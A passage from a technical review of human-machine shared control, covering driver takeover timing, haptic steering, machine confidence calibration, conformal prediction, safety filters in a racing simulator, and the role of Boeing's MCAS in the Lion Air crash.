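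Drivers also need time after their first input to steady the car and complete a manoeuvre. Researchers have suggested giving them between 5 and 15 seconds in total. Many experiments use 7 seconds, although some found that this left drivers with a poor grasp of the situation. Liang and colleagues calculated that the suggested totals allow an average of 2.65 seconds for taking over and another 6 seconds as a buffer. A car travelling at 30 m/s would cover about 260 metres in that time, so it would have to detect its approaching limits that far ahead.

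Drivers may dismiss a very early takeover request as a false alarm, so Liang and colleagues recommend predicting each driver's takeover time and adding a buffer. The right buffer for different drivers and situations is still unclear.

Cars don't always give even the minimum warning. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests of two real cars in situations beyond the limits of their steering systems. One requested a takeover an average of 0.56 seconds before leaving its lane, and the other 0.47 seconds.

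Keeping drivers aware of the road may not be enough to prepare them either. According to studies cited in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), drivers who are more aware of their surroundings put their hands on the wheel sooner, but they don't reliably take over sooner or drive better afterwards. Mental load seems to matter more. In the simulator study *Highly automated driving*, working memory was the best predictor of whether drivers avoided a collision, followed by hand-eye coordination and driving experience.

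### What happens after a takeover

Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, studied 6,206 takeovers on real roads. The cars had driver-assistance systems that require constant supervision, and drivers may take over without being asked. The researchers left out takeovers in which the driver was about to turn, change lanes or stop at a light.

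In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver acted before the system disengaged, typically by 0.08 seconds. Even traded control can therefore have a brief overlap.

Wang and Zhou measured danger by *time to collision*, the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A 30-metre gap closing at 10 m/s gives a time to collision of 3 seconds. In 2,031 cases, the car was gaining on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5% of these, time to collision fell lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. In takeovers that involved braking, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after disengagement. Wang and Zhou estimate that half the closing conflicts ended within 2.1 seconds and about three-quarters within five.

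These figures don't show that the drivers responded badly. Time to collision starts to rise only when the car is slowing, relative to the one ahead, by more than

c²/s

where c is the closing speed and s is the gap. In the example, the driver has to brake at more than 100/30 = 3.3 m/s² before the time to collision improves, and braking takes time to build up. Drivers also tend to take over when a situation is already getting worse. The study can't show what would have happened if the system had stayed on, but it does show that the danger often continues to grow after the driver has formally taken control.

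### Pushing on the same wheel

Haptic shared control avoids a complete handover by keeping the driver's hands on the wheel throughout. Abbink, Mulder and Boer (2011), in *Haptic shared control*, describe it as an arrangement in which both parties apply forces to one control, and its position directly determines what the device does. The machine calculates a target angle for the steering wheel, and a motor pulls the wheel towards it like a spring:

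torque = K(machine) × (target angle − actual angle)

K is the *stiffness*, which is how strongly the motor pulls for each degree of difference. Suppose the target is 10 degrees to the left and K is 0.2 newton metres per degree. A driver who holds the wheel straight feels a pull of 2 newton metres to the left. They can relax and let the wheel turn, resist by tensing their muscles, or add their own force in the same direction.

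A driver's arms also behave roughly like a spring, pulling the wheel towards the angle the driver wants. If we ignore the forces from the road, the wheel settles where the two torques cancel:

wheel angle = (1 − α) × driver's angle + α × machine's angle, with α = K(machine) / (K(machine) + K(driver))

This is the same weighted average as in policy blending. But here the driver can change the blend weight at any moment by tensing or relaxing. If the driver wants to go straight and the machine's settings are as before, the wheel responds like this:

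| Driver's arms | Driver's stiffness (newton metres per degree) | α | Wheel angle | Pull from the motor (newton metres) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed | 0.05 | 0.8 | 8° left | 0.4 |
| Normal grip | 0.6 | 0.25 | 2.5° left | 1.5 |
| Tensed | 1.8 | 0.1 | 1° left | 1.8 |

The driver can also learn from the pull, since a sudden tug to the left might be the first sign of an obstacle on the right or of a mistake by the machine. The machine measures how far the driver lets the wheel turn. *Consideration of communication in human–machine interaction for cooperative trajectory planning* therefore treats the wheel as a two-way communication channel.

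The driver can override the motor as long as it is weaker than their arms. If the motor is too stiff, the driver will struggle to correct its mistakes, but if it is too weak, it will give little help. According to Abbink and colleagues, most designers of fixed-stiffness systems seem to have chosen the stiffness by trial and error. Other systems vary the stiffness, including one version of Abbink and colleagues' lane-keeping system, which became stiffer as the car approached the edge of the lane.

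If the driver steers left around an obstacle and the motor pulls right, a physical average can still cause the collision that Trautman warned about. Abbink and colleagues describe a design that lowers the stiffness around the angle that would lead to a crash. In an emergency, the stiffness can become negative, so the motor pushes the wheel away from that angle on either side. Once the driver picks a side, the motor helps them steer around the obstacle. In a driving simulator, the design reduced crashes and effort compared with unaided steering, and drivers responded at least a tenth of a second sooner.

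### When the driver and the motor disagree

Haptic shared control works best when the human and the machine have similar targets. Abbink and colleagues cite a 2005 experiment by Griffiths and Gillespie in which haptic shared control improved lane-following by at least 30% and reduced the need to look at the road by about 29%. But when objects blocked the centre of the lane, the motor kept pulling drivers back towards them, and drivers used more effort and hit more objects than they did unaided.

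Switching the motor off during lane changes would avoid such conflicts only if drivers always remembered to signal. Abbink and colleagues instead let the driver change the machine's target by pushing hard enough, which felt like pushing the car over a small hill. Using the turn signal made the hill less steep. *Buzz Buzz* (2026) notes that drivers in this experiment needed more torque at the start of a lane change but stayed in their lane better than with manual steering, and felt comfortable and in control. It also cites a 2011 experiment in which drivers had 1.4 seconds to react to obstacles. They hit 15.2% of the obstacles with haptic shared control and 21.2% without it.

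To reduce conflict automatically, a system has to measure it. Varga, Ianniello and colleagues (2026), in *From Shared Control to Symbiosis*, propose two measures:

opposition = ½(1 − cos θ)

effort mismatch = difference between the sizes of the two commands / sum of their sizes

Here θ is the angle between the commands. If the person and the machine push equally hard in opposite directions, the opposition is 1 and the mismatch is 0. If they push in the same direction but one pushes three times as hard, the opposition is 0 and the mismatch is 0.5. Opposition shows that they are working against each other, whereas mismatch may only mean that one is pushing harder.

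Their system combines both measures into a conflict index and gradually moves the machine's target towards the human's, faster when the index is higher. In a simulation with slightly different targets, the machine's target converged on the human's and the conflict ended. When the machine's target stayed fixed, the two kept pushing against each other. However, the index as published can't fall below 0.5, even when both commands are identical, so the machine's target moves towards the human's whether or not there is a conflict. The simulation also gave the machine the human's exact goal, which a real system would usually have to infer.

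Yielding also isn't always the right response. If a driver is heading for an obstacle they haven't seen, opposing forces may be the only warning they get.

### Comparing the two in a simulator

Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues (2020), in *Who's the Boss?*, tested this situation by hiding some obstacles from either the driver or the machine. Eleven people drove a simulated vehicle at a constant 10 m/s past ten obstacles per run. The driver could not see two of them, the machine could not detect another two, and both could detect the other six. Each obstacle came into view 40 metres ahead, which left about 4 seconds to avoid it.

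In the button condition, the machine steered until the driver pressed a button to take over. In the haptic condition, the driver and the machine steered together. In a third condition, the driver steered until the machine predicted a collision and took over. Drivers completed three runs in each condition.

| Obstacles hit | Button takeover | Haptic shared control | Machine takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
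| Visible to both | 2.5% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Hidden from the driver | 6.1% | 4.5% | 28.8% |
| Hidden from the machine | 1.5% | 3.0% | 0% |
| All obstacles | 3.0% | 1.8% | 6.7% |

Haptic shared control had the lowest overall collision rate, with six collisions in 330 encounters compared with ten for button takeover, but the overall differences weren't statistically significant. The clearest result was that machine takeover had a high collision rate when the driver couldn't see the obstacle, because drivers often kept hold of the wheel and resisted.

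When drivers avoided the obstacle, they also took a better path around it with haptic shared control. Their vehicles began to swerve 11.25 metres before the obstacle on average, compared with 10.39 metres with button takeover, a difference of about a tenth of a second. They also strayed less far from the centre of the road (2.48 metres compared with 2.63). Both differences were only just statistically significant.

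Combining the two drivers also caused some new errors. When driving alone, neither the participants nor the machine hit any obstacle they could detect, but together they hit 9 of the 594 obstacles that both could detect across the three shared conditions. The experiment may understate the problems of traded control, because participants knew that the machine would miss two obstacles in every 90-second run. Real failures are rarer, and drivers may be less ready for them.

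### Speed, attention and responsibility

*Shared control versus traded control in driving* (De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) is written as a debate. Abbink argues for haptic shared control as long as drivers remain responsible for dealing with failures. De Winter argues for traded control, and Petermeijer looks for common ground.

On speed, Abbink cites a simulator study in which the automation failed without warning just before a curve. Drivers using haptic shared control stayed on the road, while all those who had left the steering to the automation drove off it. De Winter replies that a complete sensor failure at such a bad moment is very unlikely, and that keeping a person involved has its own drawbacks. De Winter calculates from another simulator experiment that if a machine steered correctly in 99% of emergencies, there would be 10 collisions per 1,000 emergencies if it took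 over completely, 55 with stiff haptic guidance and 228 with weak guidance. The calculation depends on how often the machine is right, and it covers sudden takeovers by the machine rather than handovers to the driver.

The two approaches also differ in how much attention they require from the driver. Traded control may let the driver do something else, provided the car can give enough warning before the driver has to take over. Haptic shared control doesn't allow this, because the driver has to keep steering. Abbink expects the constant physical contact to keep drivers alert and help them understand the machine's limits. Petermeijer finds this plausible but points out that there is little evidence for it, and that a driver may hold the wheel without paying attention. De Winter adds that drivers may use the extra help to take more risks. In one simulator study, drivers averaged 113.3 km/h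 with haptic steering help and 105.7 km/h without it.

Traded control should make it easier to know who is in control, but this depends on how the driver takes over. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) describes a simulator in which the driver takes over by turning the wheel with a torque of more than 0.2 newton metres. The machine gradually regains authority once the torque has stayed below that level for a second. On a wheel 38 cm across, 0.2 newton metres takes a force of about one newton at the rim, roughly the weight of a small apple. The driver can therefore take over easily, but perhaps also by accident.

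With haptic shared control, drivers may not feel the motor when they are already following its target. De Winter notes that they therefore can't rely on feel to know whether it is on. A system can record both torques, but if a crash follows a compromise between them, the record won't be enough to determine who was responsible. Traded control gives a clearer record, although it can still be unfair to hold a driver responsible just because control formally passed to them half a second before a crash. Abbink cites a study in which people asked about a crash caused by a sudden automation failure blamed the driver more than the manufacturer or the legislator.

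In the debate, Abbink accepts traded control once the automation is reliable enough for manufacturers to take responsibility while it is on. Petermeijer recommends it for structured environments such as motorways, where a car can request a takeover well in advance or bring itself to safety. Haptic shared control would suit moderately complex roads where the machine's limits are harder to predict. In very complex city traffic, the driver might have to steer alone.

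Petermeijer and colleagues also compared traded control with haptic shared control on a test track, using the same steering algorithm for both. The algorithm guided the car uncomfortably close to a parked one. With traded control, drivers took over and the automation switched off. With haptic shared control, the automation stayed on and drivers could steer further away, but they had to push against the motor. Drivers preferred haptic shared control in this situation.

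## Can the machine tell when it is right?

On that test track, drivers had to notice the algorithm's mistake themselves. A machine that could estimate when it was likely to be wrong could reduce its influence or hand over control before anyone had to correct it. Blending, expected-cost help and some traded-control systems all depend on such estimates. Designers disagree about how much influence the machine's confidence should have.

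### How sure is sure enough?

Suppose a correct takeover saves the person a time G, and a wrong one costs a time L. If the machine is right with probability p, taking over saves an average of

pG − (1 − p)L

This is positive only if

p > L / (G + L)

If a correct takeover saves 4 seconds and a mistaken one wastes 6, the machine should take over when it is more than 60% likely to be right. If a mistake wastes 20 seconds, that threshold rises to 83%. If a mistake might break a jug, and the person considers such a mistake 99 times as bad as a correct takeover is good, the threshold rises to 99%.

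The rule also explains the earlier estimate that wrong takeovers in Dragan and Srinivasa's 2012 study cost about five times what right ones saved. Their break-even error rate of just under 16% puts p at about 0.84, so L/G is about 0.84/0.16, or 5.25. (This ratio comes from putting their figure into the formula, not from their paper.)

The rule works only if p, the machine's estimated probability of being right, is accurate. If a correct takeover saves 4 seconds (G) and a wrong one loses 20 (L), a p of 90% gives an expected saving of 1.6 seconds per takeover. But if the machine is actually right 70% of the time, each takeover loses 3.2 seconds on average.

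Partial authority makes the machine's errors less harmful, but only under certain conditions. If the gain and the loss both grow in proportion to the blend weight α, the best weight is always 0 or 1, so there is no reason to blend. Blending makes sense if the loss grows faster than the gain, perhaps because people can easily correct a weak pull but not a strong one. For example, suppose the machine is right with probability p, the gain when it is right is αG, and the loss when it is wrong is α²L. The best weight is then pG/(2(1 − p)L), up to a maximum of 1. With p at 0.8 and L five times G, the best weight is 0.4, although a full takeover would do more harm than good on average.

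### Correcting overconfidence

Neural networks usually produce a probability with each prediction, but these probabilities are often too high. In *When to Act*, Gaus, Ilg and Haeufle (2026) measured this problem for a planned device that would steady the movements of people with tremor or poor coordination. Their network predicted a person's next action, such as reaching, pouring or cutting, from two seconds of data on gaze, hand movements and the scene. It chose among 21 kinds of action in recordings of 32 people in kitchens, and was right about 40% of the time. On average, its confidence differed from its accuracy by about 40 percentage points.

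They corrected this with recordings of people who weren't in the training data. They compared the network's confidence with how often it was right, then fitted a rising curve that converts confidence into accuracy. If the network was right in only 45% of the cases where its confidence was 90%, the curve would turn 90% into 45%. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell to about 4 percentage points, while accuracy stayed almost the same.

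The device would help only when its corrected confidence reached a threshold τ. If confidence above τ is never more than ε too high, the device is right in at least τ − ε of the cases where it acts. With a threshold of 0.85 and an error of 0.04, it would be right in at least 81% of those cases. But the 0.04 is an average over all predictions, and the guarantee requires a limit on the error in the cases where the device acts.

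Gaus and colleagues then replayed the recordings. With a threshold of 0.5, help was right 62% of the time before correction and 80% after it. Part of the improvement came from the corrected system acting less than half as often. Even at 80%, the device would do more harm than good if wrong help set the person back five times as much as right help benefited them, as in the 2012 study. A higher threshold might fix that, but would leave the person with even less help.

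The recordings also showed people without the movement disorders the device is meant for, so the correction may not work for its users. And calibration adds no information about what the person wants. A machine that gives each of two cups a 50% chance of being the one the person wants may be perfectly calibrated, but it can't help choose between them.

### Confidence about the goal

Confidence can refer to the person's goal, to what the machine perceives or to the machine's own skill, and designers need to specify which.

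In *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks*, Genua, Tabasso and colleagues (2026) base authority on confidence about the goal. They infer the goal from joystick movements and gaze, then calculate the *entropy* of the result, which measures how evenly the probability is spread across the n possible goals:

H = −Σ p(g) log p(g) / log n

The entropy H is 1 if all the goals are equally likely and 0 if one is certain. The machine's weight is 1 − H. With six objects, one at 90% and the others at 2% each, H is about 0.27 and the machine's weight is 0.73. With two objects at 90% and 10%, the machine's weight is only 0.53. The chance of choosing the wrong object is 10% in both cases, so entropy doesn't correspond directly to the break-even rule. It also doesn't reflect how bad a mistake would be.

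Twenty people used a game controller to pick items out of a container in a set order. Genua and colleagues compared their method with two others. One left the person in control until the hand was close to a target chosen in advance, and the other weighted all possible targets by distance.

| Average per item | Entropy | Preset target | Distance to all targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 4.4 s | 11.2 s | 24.7 s |
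| Length of the hand's path | 0.47 m | 0.84 m | 2.37 m |
| Joystick input (relative units) | 19.7 | 49.8 | 108.1 |

The entropy method gave the machine much more authority than the preset target did, but people felt about as much in control with both. The results show that early help can be valuable, but not that entropy is the best way to set authority, because neither of the other methods used gaze to infer the goal. Genua and colleagues plan to test how much gaze contributes. Their system took an average of 2.6 seconds to reach 90% confidence in one item, but that doesn't show that these estimates were right 90% of the time.

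### Confidence about perception

*SPIRIT* (Lee, Balachandran and colleagues, 2026) bases authority on how well the machine perceives its target. The robot arm hangs from a platform that steadies itself with propellers. The operator steers it remotely by moving a second arm, which pushes back to guide the operator's hand. A neural network estimates the target's position from a 3D sensor, and a statistical model estimates the uncertainty. If the total variance is below a threshold, the machine's weight is 0.5. Otherwise, the guidance switches off and the weight is 0.

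Fifteen people with little or no experience of remote control used the arm to grasp an industrial valve. When perception worked, they averaged 62 seconds with the guidance and 149 seconds with the same interface but no guidance. In tests where perception failed, everyone succeeded with the system that could switch its guidance off, averaging 78 seconds. Only 40% succeeded with guidance that stayed on, averaging 335 seconds.

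To avoid breaking the robot, Lee and colleagues imitated the failure's effect on the always-on system by shaking its guidance ten times a second. The comparison is therefore clearer evidence of the value of switching off bad guidance than of how reliably the system would detect natural failures. In addition, switching off helps only if the person can do the task alone.

### Confidence about skill

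For a self-driving vehicle, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration*, estimate whether the machine's own way of driving is better than one it learned from a person. The machine first learns a driving policy from a supervisor who takes over when necessary. It then develops a second policy by trial and error. For each policy, a network predicts the total future reward, Q, and its standard deviation, σ. The probability that the machine's own policy is better is

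Φ((Q(own) − Q(human)) / √(σ(own)² + σ(human)²))

where Φ converts the result into a probability using a bell curve. The machine uses its own policy only if this probability is above 85%. If its predicted reward is 105, with a σ of 3, and the human-guided policy's is 100, with a σ of 4, the probability is 84% and the human-guided policy stays in control.

During the trial-and-error stage, performance in simulation initially fell by 20% with this rule, by 50% when the machine simply chose the policy with the higher predicted reward, and by 70% when it stopped using the human-guided policy. The final system reached its destination in 91% of tests, compared with 83% for the human-guided policy alone.

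These results support taking uncertainty into account when comparing policies, but the "human" in the second stage was a fixed policy rather than a live driver, and it couldn't resist, adapt or change its destination. The 85% is the network's own estimate, and Li and colleagues tested how it affected driving, not how well calibrated it was.

### When the person's goal isn't on the list

Most intent-inference methods divide all the probability among known goals. If the person wants something else, the machine may assign nearly all of it to a wrong goal.

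Suppose the person is reaching for a sugar bowl, but the machine considers only two cups. The path so far is a 30 cm detour for the left-hand cup and a 20 cm detour for the right-hand one. If each 5 cm of detour divides the likelihood by e, the relative likelihoods are e^−6 and e^−4, or about 0.25% and 1.8%. Neither cup explains the movement well, but the right-hand one explains it better, so its probability is 88%. If the detours grow to 60 cm and 40 cm, that probability rises to 98%, even though both cups now explain the movement much less well.

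Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, observed this effect with a simulated arm. As an expert steered towards a goal the system did not know, the probability it assigned to one of its known goals quickly approached 1. A blend based on that probability would have given the person no authority.

Their method, Confidence-Aware Shared Autonomy (CASA), first asks whether any known goal explains the person's movements well enough. For each goal, it calculates

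β = tk / 2D

Here t is the number of time steps so far, k is the number of independent movements in each action, and D is the cost of the detour for that goal. Dividing by the detour alone would penalize long tasks, because small errors accumulate, so the formula allows a larger detour as time passes. (The version they use adds a constant to D, which keeps β finite on a perfect path.) The machine's weight is

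α = max(0, 1 − 1/β)

where β is the value for the most likely goal. After 10 steps with three movements each, tk is 30. If D is 3, β is 5 and the machine's weight is 0.8. If D is 30, β is 0.5 and the person has full control. Unlike a probability, β can be low for every goal at once.

Eleven people, most with technical backgrounds, steered the simulated arm with a keyboard. The study compared CASA with unaided steering and with a blend based on distance to the predicted goal. On a task with a known goal, CASA performed about as well as the blend and required less effort than unaided steering. When the goal was unknown or the task was unfamiliar (pouring from a cup), people made smaller errors and pressed fewer keys with CASA than with the blend. Their performance was close to unaided steering because CASA mostly left control to them.

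CASA can also learn a missing task. After five demonstrations, it reduced effort on both unfamiliar tasks but didn't improve accuracy on the simpler one.

Zurek and colleagues warn that very noisy steering towards a known goal may look like a new task. CASA might therefore withdraw help from someone with a severe tremor, who may need it most. It can also miss an unknown goal that lies on the way to a known one. If the sugar bowl is directly in front of the right-hand cup, reaching for the bowl looks the same as reaching for the cup until the hand gets to the bowl.

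### Searching for failures

User studies cover only a few arrangements of objects, so they can miss the ones that cause failures. In *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020) had a computer search for failures of Javdani and colleagues' expected-cost method. Each simulated scenario specified where two or three bottles stood and how a person steered towards one of them. The search sorted scenarios into a grid, for example by the distance between the bottles and the noise in the steering, and kept the slowest scenario in each cell. It then made small changes to these scenarios to find slower ones or fill empty cells.

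After 10,000 simulations, one such search had filled 62.8% of its grid, compared with 22.3% for random sampling. Unsurprisingly, very noisy steering sometimes led the robot to the wrong bottle. But the robot also failed with almost perfect steering when one bottle was close behind the other. It stopped at the nearer bottle and stayed there while the simulated person kept steering towards the farther one.

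Fontaine and Nikolaidis traced this to the software's cost function, which fell as the hand came close to any bottle, so passing the nearer bottle made that bottle seem much more likely to be the goal. The simulated person also pushed more gently near each point on the planned path, so the machine's command cancelled the push. A harder push would have freed the arm, but a real user would have had to work against the robot. Removing the drop in cost fixed the failure in simulation. The researchers also reproduced some of the scenarios on a real robot with a joystick.

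When a machine is extremely certain of one goal, correcting it takes a long time. If each corrective push makes the other goal four times as likely relative to the first, it takes seven pushes to change the estimate of a machine that is 99.99% certain, but three if its certainty is limited to 95%. Designers could penalize actions that make the machine extremely certain of one goal, or have the machine always allow for the possibility that the person will change goals.

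*Shared Autonomy with Learned Latent Actions* (2020) describes a related failure in a system that learns what each joystick movement should do. Once the robot was confident that the user wanted one coffee cup, simulated users who changed their minds could not steer it to another, because no joystick movement led there. Training the system to keep other goals reachable fixed the problem.

These searches find failures and often reveal their causes. *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization* (Nikolaidis, 2024) reports that this approach has since revealed previously unknown failures in deployed robots. But the searches favor bad cases, so they can't measure how often a machine is wrong in ordinary use, and the break-even rule requires that rate.

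### What conformal prediction guarantees

*Conformal prediction* uses past errors to build a range or set of answers that should include the right one at a chosen rate. Suppose the machine has predicted the person's intended speed 99 times, and the 90th smallest error was 3 cm/s. If the next case is just like the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being no more than 3 cm/s. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives the general formula. With N past errors, the chance that the next one is no larger than the kth smallest is k/(N + 1).

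The guarantee doesn't depend on how the machine makes its predictions, but it requires the cases to be *exchangeable*, meaning that any order of them is equally likely. It also holds only on average, so the range could be right 99% of the time for easy reaches and 50% of the time for hard ones and still meet the target overall.

*Conformalized Teleoperation* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) uses an adaptive version with a network that converts joystick input into the movements of seven joints. The range widens after each miss and narrows slightly after each success. With a target of 90%, each miss has nine times the effect of a success, so the two balance when one prediction in ten misses. This balance holds in the long run even if the data change.

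However, a task may be too short for this long-run guarantee to be of much use. With Zhao and colleagues' settings, the difference between the actual and target miss rates is guaranteed to be at most about 181/T after T steps. Guaranteeing a difference of no more than five percentage points therefore takes 3,620 steps, or about six minutes at ten commands a second. They acknowledge that robots work for limited periods, and rely on experiments to show that the method is useful sooner.

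In a cup-grasping test, the network's original ranges included the intended movement 52.7% of the time, compared with 92.6% for the adaptive ranges. For someone who took very indirect routes, the adaptive ranges raised the figure from 68.8% to 90.2%. When people used the joystick differently from those in the training data, the original ranges included the intended movement less than 10% of the time. The adaptive ranges did better but didn't reach 90% in the short test.

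The method can score each prediction as a hit or a miss only if the person's intention is known. In these tests, the researchers had demonstrations that supplied this information, but a robot in someone's kitchen usually doesn't. The method also can't distinguish uncertainty that arises because people want different things from uncertainty that arises because they move imprecisely. The robot might need to ask what the person wants in the first case and help steady their movements in the second.

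A range or set can also meet its target without being useful. In *Uncertainty-Aware Action Segmentation for Human-to-Robot Assembly Teleoperation* (2026), sets meant to include the correct action 93% of the time did so more than 96% of the time. But the average set contained about 21 of the 22 possible actions.

### Help changes the evidence

Calibration starts with a record of what people did and how often the machine guessed their goal correctly. But the machine infers the goal from the person's commands, and people steer differently once they have help, so a record of unaided steering may no longer apply. *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems* (2024) notes that goal-prediction methods rely on strong assumptions about users' behavior that may not hold in practice.

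Conformal prediction has the same problem, because helped and unhelped movements are no longer exchangeable. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) addresses it for robots moving among pedestrians. An earlier method calculated its safety distances from simulations that contained only people. The newer method simulates how people would respond to the robot's current plan, recalculates the distances, and revises the plan. A shared-control system could do something similar, but it would need a good model of how its user responds to help.

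The machine's help can also make its predictions look more accurate than they are. If the arm moves firmly to the left-hand cup and the person settles for it, the system will log a correct prediction. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), the robot takes full control when the user releases the joystick. This lets people delegate once they see that the robot has the right goal, but someone might also let go because they are tired or distracted.

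Designers can reduce the problem by showing people the machine's estimate so they can correct it early. Legible Shared Autonomy does this through the robot's motion. *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026) describes displays that put a box around the most likely object, or around every candidate along with its confidence score. These displays also change how people steer, so designers would have to calibrate the machine with the display on.

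### Tests that would settle the question

Designers most need to know how often a confident takeover is right once people are used to the help. To measure this, researchers could stop the machine from taking over in a random sample of the cases where it normally would. The person's unassisted choice would show whether the machine had the right goal. Comparing these cases with actual takeovers would also give estimates of G and L. The test should include goals the machine doesn't know, about as often as they occur in daily life, and users who steer as unsteadily as the intended customers.

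Testing whether the machine can tell when it is right would take far more data than most current studies collect. If the machine were right in 84% of 100 cases, the margin of error would be about 7 percentage points. Reducing it to 2 points would take about 1,300 cases, and more if many came from the same people. In Genua and colleagues' study, 20 participants picked up 120 items with the entropy method.

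Aggressive help would be justified if the machine's confident takeovers were right more often than the break-even point, even when some users had goals the machine didn't know about. If they fell somewhat short of that point, blending the commands with a cap on the machine's share of control might still be worthwhile, provided people could easily correct its mistakes. If the machine were wrong about equally often at high and low confidence, designers would have no reason to base its share of control on its confidence.

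## What sudden overrides do

Even a machine that is usually right can cause trouble if it acts abruptly. In an *override*, the machine replaces the person's command with its own without being asked. A surprised person may resist, or try to correct a problem the machine has already fixed.

### What makes an override sudden

Suppose a driver is coasting at 20 m/s towards a stationary lorry. The car could brake at 2 m/s² or at 8 m/s². It could sound a warning one second before braking or give none. The driver may have seen the lorry and understand why the car is braking, or fog may hide it. Pressing the accelerator may cancel the braking or have no effect.

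Cancelling an override does not undo its effects. If a car travelling at 20 m/s brakes at 8 m/s² for two seconds before the driver cancels the braking, it will be moving at only 4 m/s, perhaps in the fast lane of a motorway.

Designers can't choose an override's timing and strength independently. A car travelling at 20 m/s can stop within 50 metres by braking at 4 m/s², but it has to brake at 8 m/s² to stop within 25 metres. A gentle override therefore works only if it starts early.

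### Two filters on a racing circuit

Oh and colleagues compared a late, large override with an earlier, smaller one. Eighty-three unpaid volunteers from a university raced a simulated BMW around the Silverstone circuit against one less powerful car. Twenty-nine had the last-resort filter, which takes over completely at the edge of the safe set. Another 29 had the barrier filter, which starts correcting sooner, and 25 had no help. The typical participant had driven a car but never raced, and the groups had similar experience.

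Everyone drove unaided for five minutes, then for ten minutes with whatever help their group had, then unaided for five more. Before the second session, all the drivers, including those who would get no help, heard that an AI might help them. This made differences between the groups less likely to come from merely believing in the help.

Both filters used the same learned safety values and the same emergency command. The barrier filter tested 2,000 mixtures of the driver's command and the emergency command, and used the one closest to the driver's that met its safety condition. In effect, it blended the two commands with the smallest machine weight the condition allowed. Arrows on the screen showed the direction and size of every correction as it happened, but neither filter warned the driver in advance.

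| | Last-resort filter | Barrier filter |
|---|---|---|
| Share of driving time with a correction | 19.7% | 30.3% |
| Average change to the driver's command | 0.305 | 0.184 |

The size of a correction is the straight-line distance between the driver's command and the executed command, with steering, throttle and brake each ranging from −1 to 1. If the averages include moments without corrections, as the paper's graphs do, a typical correction was about 1.5 with the last-resort filter and 0.6 with the barrier filter.

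The barrier group had almost no failures, significantly fewer than the group without a filter. It also had fewer than the last-resort group, but that difference wasn't significant. Collisions with the other car didn't differ significantly between the groups. Oh and colleagues suggest that drivers without a filter may have avoided some collisions because they often overtook too fast and ran off the track instead.

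Drivers with the barrier filter felt significantly more in control than drivers with the last-resort filter, and rated the drive as smoother and more satisfying. They were also more satisfied than drivers with no help, though the two groups' sense of control did not differ significantly. In the last-resort group, the sense of control dropped from the first session to the second. The simulator didn't move, so these ratings don't reflect the jolt an abrupt override would cause in a real car.

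The study's evidence on surprise itself is weaker. Drivers who had the last-resort filter rated it as less predictable than drivers without help rated an imaginary assistant. But answers to the two survey questions on predictability were barely consistent with each other. Their Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of this consistency, was 0.175, and researchers usually look for at least 0.7.

The third session removed the filters to test whether drivers had come to rely on them. The group that never had a filter improved its average final lap time from session to session. Both filter groups were fastest in the second session, when the barrier group was the only one to average less than three minutes. In the third, both slowed down and were slightly slower than the group that never had a filter. The barrier filter's gentler corrections didn't prevent this slowdown. The pattern fits over-reliance,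 but none of the differences was significant.

The comparison can't separate the effects of acting early and acting gently, because the barrier filter did both. In a further test, Oh and colleagues replaced the human with an automatic driver and tried ten settings of the barrier filter. Settings that made it act earlier produced smoother driving but increased the average change to the driver's commands, so early action may make help more comfortable without leaving the person more control. They chose a compromise setting for the main study.

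### How MCAS acted on one faulty sensor

Oh and colleagues warn that surprising automation can be fatal, citing research on the Boeing 737 MAX. The plane's larger engines tended to push its nose up at a high *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If this angle is too high, the wing stalls, or loses lift. Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that moved part of the tail to bring the nose down.

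*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes how MCAS worked. MCAS pushed the nose down only in manual flight with the wing flaps retracted, when an angle-of-attack sensor gave a reading above a threshold. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with the *trim* switches on the control wheel, which adjust the tail's angle. If the reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

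According to the FAA, the US aviation regulator, MCAS reset whenever a pilot released the trim switch, however briefly the pilot had used it. With a sensor stuck on a high reading, each correction therefore led MCAS to push the nose down again.

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with its left sensor reading about 20 degrees higher than the right. Indonesian investigators found that a replacement sensor was miscalibrated, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). Soon after the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS moved the tail for ten seconds, and the pilots trimmed it back. Later in the flight, MCAS acted more than 20 times in six minutes. All 189 people on board died.

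Indonesia's official *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (KNKT, 2019) describes how the crew lost control. The captain had kept the plane at a workable altitude by trimming against each automatic nose-down push, but he handed control to the first officer without mentioning this. The next push lasted eight seconds and moved the trim from 5.4 units to 3.4. The first officer restored only 0.2 units. After further pushes, the force on the control column reached 103 pounds (46 kg), and the plane was still descending.

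The crew could have switched MCAS off by using two cutout switches to disconnect the electric trim. Another captain had done this on the plane's previous flight, which had the same fault, and that crew trimmed by hand until they landed. KNKT suggests that discussing the plane's faults with an engineer before take-off may have helped that crew.

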